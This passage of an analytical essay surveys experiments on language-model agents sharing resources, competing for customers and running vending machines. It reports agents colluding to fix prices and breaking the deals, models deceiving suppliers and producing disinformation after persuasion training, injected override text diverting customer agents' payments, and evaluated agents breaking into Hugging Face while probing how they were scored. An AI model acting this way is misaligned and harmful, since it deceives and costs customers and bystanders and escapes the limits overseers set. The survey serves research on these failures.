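Whether the Llama agents harmed one another depends on the outcome used for comparison. Each ended up with 20 tons more than if they had never fished, but 100 tons less than if they had fished sustainably.

These losses may be due more to the models' limited ability than to selfish incentives. The instructions deliberately encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models how much to harvest without any group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and success on this test correlated strongly with survival in the simulation. A model that can't predict that the lake will collapse may empty it without putting its own interests first.

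The effect of adding a one-sentence reminder to the agents' instructions supports this explanation. With the reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, survival increased by four months on average and each agent's gain rose by 29 units. The researchers present the reminder as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many couldn't calculate, so the moral reasoning may have contributed little.

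Conversation helped as well. Among the four best models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more.

In one version, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% of runs to 33.3%, the average gain from 66.0 to 34.8, and equality from 94.4 to 71.7 on a scale of 100. However, the newcomer also didn't know what the group had agreed, which may explain part of the damage. In at least one run, the others persuaded it to take less.

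### Whether better reasoning prevents collapse

More recent studies suggest that weak reasoning is only part of the explanation, since an agent may know how much it can sustainably take and still take more. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) ran eleven models in a shared-resource game where some agents held power over others, and tested the models' reasoning separately. GPT-4o and o3 reasoned accurately and sustained the resource for a long time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on several of the reasoning tasks, but their groups survived for less time.

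Reasoning may even make matters worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) concerns public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. According to its title, reasoning models become free-riders in these games, benefiting from the fund without contributing their share. The strong result for o3, a reasoning model, in the shared-lake game suggests the opposite. A player in a public goods game always gains by holding back its own money, while even a selfish agent fishing in a shared lake has some reason to leave fish for next month. Better reasoning about one's own interests could therefore have opposite effects in the two games.

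Cooperation can also fade with time. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), cooperation among language-model agents fell by about 0.031 a round over ten rounds, on the study's own scale. When the researchers made 10% of the agents reliable cooperators, the decline almost vanished, and with 20%, cooperation grew by about 0.012 a round. GPT-4.1 was the most cooperative model at the start, but without these agents its cooperation fell fastest, so a single round would have been misleading. Human players in public goods games also tend to start generously and then contribute less.

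The choice of model also matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the models in the study had become alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. They included nine frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each of which played 38 games against opponents with fixed strategies. These nine played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their results for any particular game are uncertain. Because their opponents couldn't adapt, these games are closer to the case where A treats B as part of the environment.

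### Comparing scarcity with plenty

GovSim never changed how fast the fish multiplied, so it can't show what scarcity contributed. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) varied the resource's growth rate and the agents' attitudes. In its first simulations, the agents followed simple rules. Altruistic groups lasted longer when the resource grew slowly, because selfish groups harvested too much and crashed, but selfish groups did better when it grew quickly.

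They then gave language models altruistic or selfish instructions. In the harsh setting, groups of smaller models collapsed early whichever instructions they had, so the instructions had no clear effect. This again shows that lack of skill can hide any effect of incentives. In the rich setting, smaller models often survived longer with selfish instructions, while altruistic agents sometimes harvested so little that they starved. There was enough for everyone, so selfishness did no harm and restraint brought little benefit. This fits the account in which harm depends on how hard agents push against a limit.

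If there isn't enough to keep every agent alive, no rule for sharing can save the whole group, so a collapse is little evidence of whether the agents were willing to cooperate. Researchers can separate such impossible situations from mismanaged ones by calculating what a competent planner could have achieved. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) did this for language-model agents that share an energy supply, and used abundance as a control condition. If agents run down a supply that a planner could have sustained, scarcity alone can't explain the collapse. The paper's title describes the agents' overuse as self-defeating and as a failure of coordination, which suggests that the agents lost by their own standards as well as the group's.

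### Training models to win customers and votes

In the experiments so far, the agents that did the taking could also lose. When companies compete for customers, much of the loss may fall on people who aren't competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

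They used GPT-4o to check how often the messages were misleading or otherwise harmful. The default here is the same model before training.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaigning | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
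| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigning | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model invented the material of a watch case. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation.

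The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version with the larger sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. The "increase in sales" is also a margin in head-to-head contests between the trained model and its untrained self, where any gain for one is a loss for the other. The trained model won about 56% of these contests.

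Qwen's sales pitches are the oddest case because they don't fit the idea of a bargain. Misrepresentation rose by 57% with the first training method, from about nine pitches in a thousand to about fourteen, yet the model won almost exactly half of its contests, so deception wasn't making it more successful.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Each model learned from choices between two of its own messages, and a company without rivals could train its sales model the same way. The simulated audience's approval served as a proxy, so the result resembles overoptimisation of a single model's reward more than a contest between agents that respond to each other. El and Zou counted misleading messages but didn't measure what buyers or voters lost by believing them. They did test whether the gain in appeal carried over to people, and human participants preferred the trained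 Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Shopping agents that make mistakes

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured customers' gains and losses directly. It used a simulated market where customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. A purchase that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and one that misses any requirement is worth nothing. If the dishes a customer wants usually cost $10, buying them for $9 from a suitable restaurant leaves the customer $11 better off. Paying the same price at an unsuitable restaurant leaves the customer $9 worse off.

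The researchers added up these results over all customers and compared the total with the totals from several simple ways of choosing. Agents based on the stronger models did better than picking either a random restaurant or the cheapest one from those with the right menu. When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The total does not measure how many individual customers lost money.

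More choice made customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Each extra result was another option to check, but most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

Customers' agents also favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever choosing the third. A slow business with a better offer therefore loses sales to a fast one, even though no customer wants this and no business has to do anything hostile.

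In some trials, the researchers had one business try to gain at the others' expense with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about its competitors, or text meant to override the instructions of customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the override text often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. Because the researchers wrote the deceptions, the trials show how much a dishonest business could take, but not how often an agent would choose to cheat.

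Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to their agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. An agent that shares its user's objective exactly can still leave the user worse off. Neither side learned from experience in this market. If businesses could adapt, they would presumably exploit the customer agents' bias towards early offers.

### Price agreements between sellers

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, gives models more freedom to choose their own tactics. In the single-player version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the average of five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. In the Arena version, where several models run machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

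In 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, writes that the models were paying $1.50 for a drink and that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose three sellers each run a drinks machine, and 300 customers each buy one drink from the cheapest. If the sellers agree to charge $2.15, each sells 100 drinks and makes a profit of $65. If one then cuts its price to $2.14, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. If the others respond and the price falls to $1.60, each seller makes only $10. The sellers together then make $165 less than under the agreement, and customers save that amount. Breaking the agreement therefore harms the other sellers, although keeping it harms customers if harm is measured against a competitive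 price.

Sol didn't win the contest with its tactic. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. A balance measures how well a seller did, but not how much more its customers paid.

Misconduct may not be necessary for success either. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison. If he is right, the two models behaved quite differently under the same incentives.

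The instructions may also explain some of the misconduct. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the task was to maximise profit, and that the models faced no effective enforcement and knew they were in a simulation. It also reports worse behaviour in the Arena than in the single-player version, which is some evidence that rivalry matters. But the Arena adds both rivals and a way to conspire with them, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

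Price-fixing also appeared in a simpler market. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds and could send messages. Every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices. The experiment had no scripted traders for comparison, so there is no clear baseline for measuring the buyers' loss.

Conversation helped agents in GovSim preserve a resource they all depended on, but in these markets it helped sellers take more from buyers who had no part in the agreement. Both results would count as successes on a measure of only how well agents cooperate with one another.

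In July 2026, outside any simulation, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (August 2026), which evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. If so, Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a rival.
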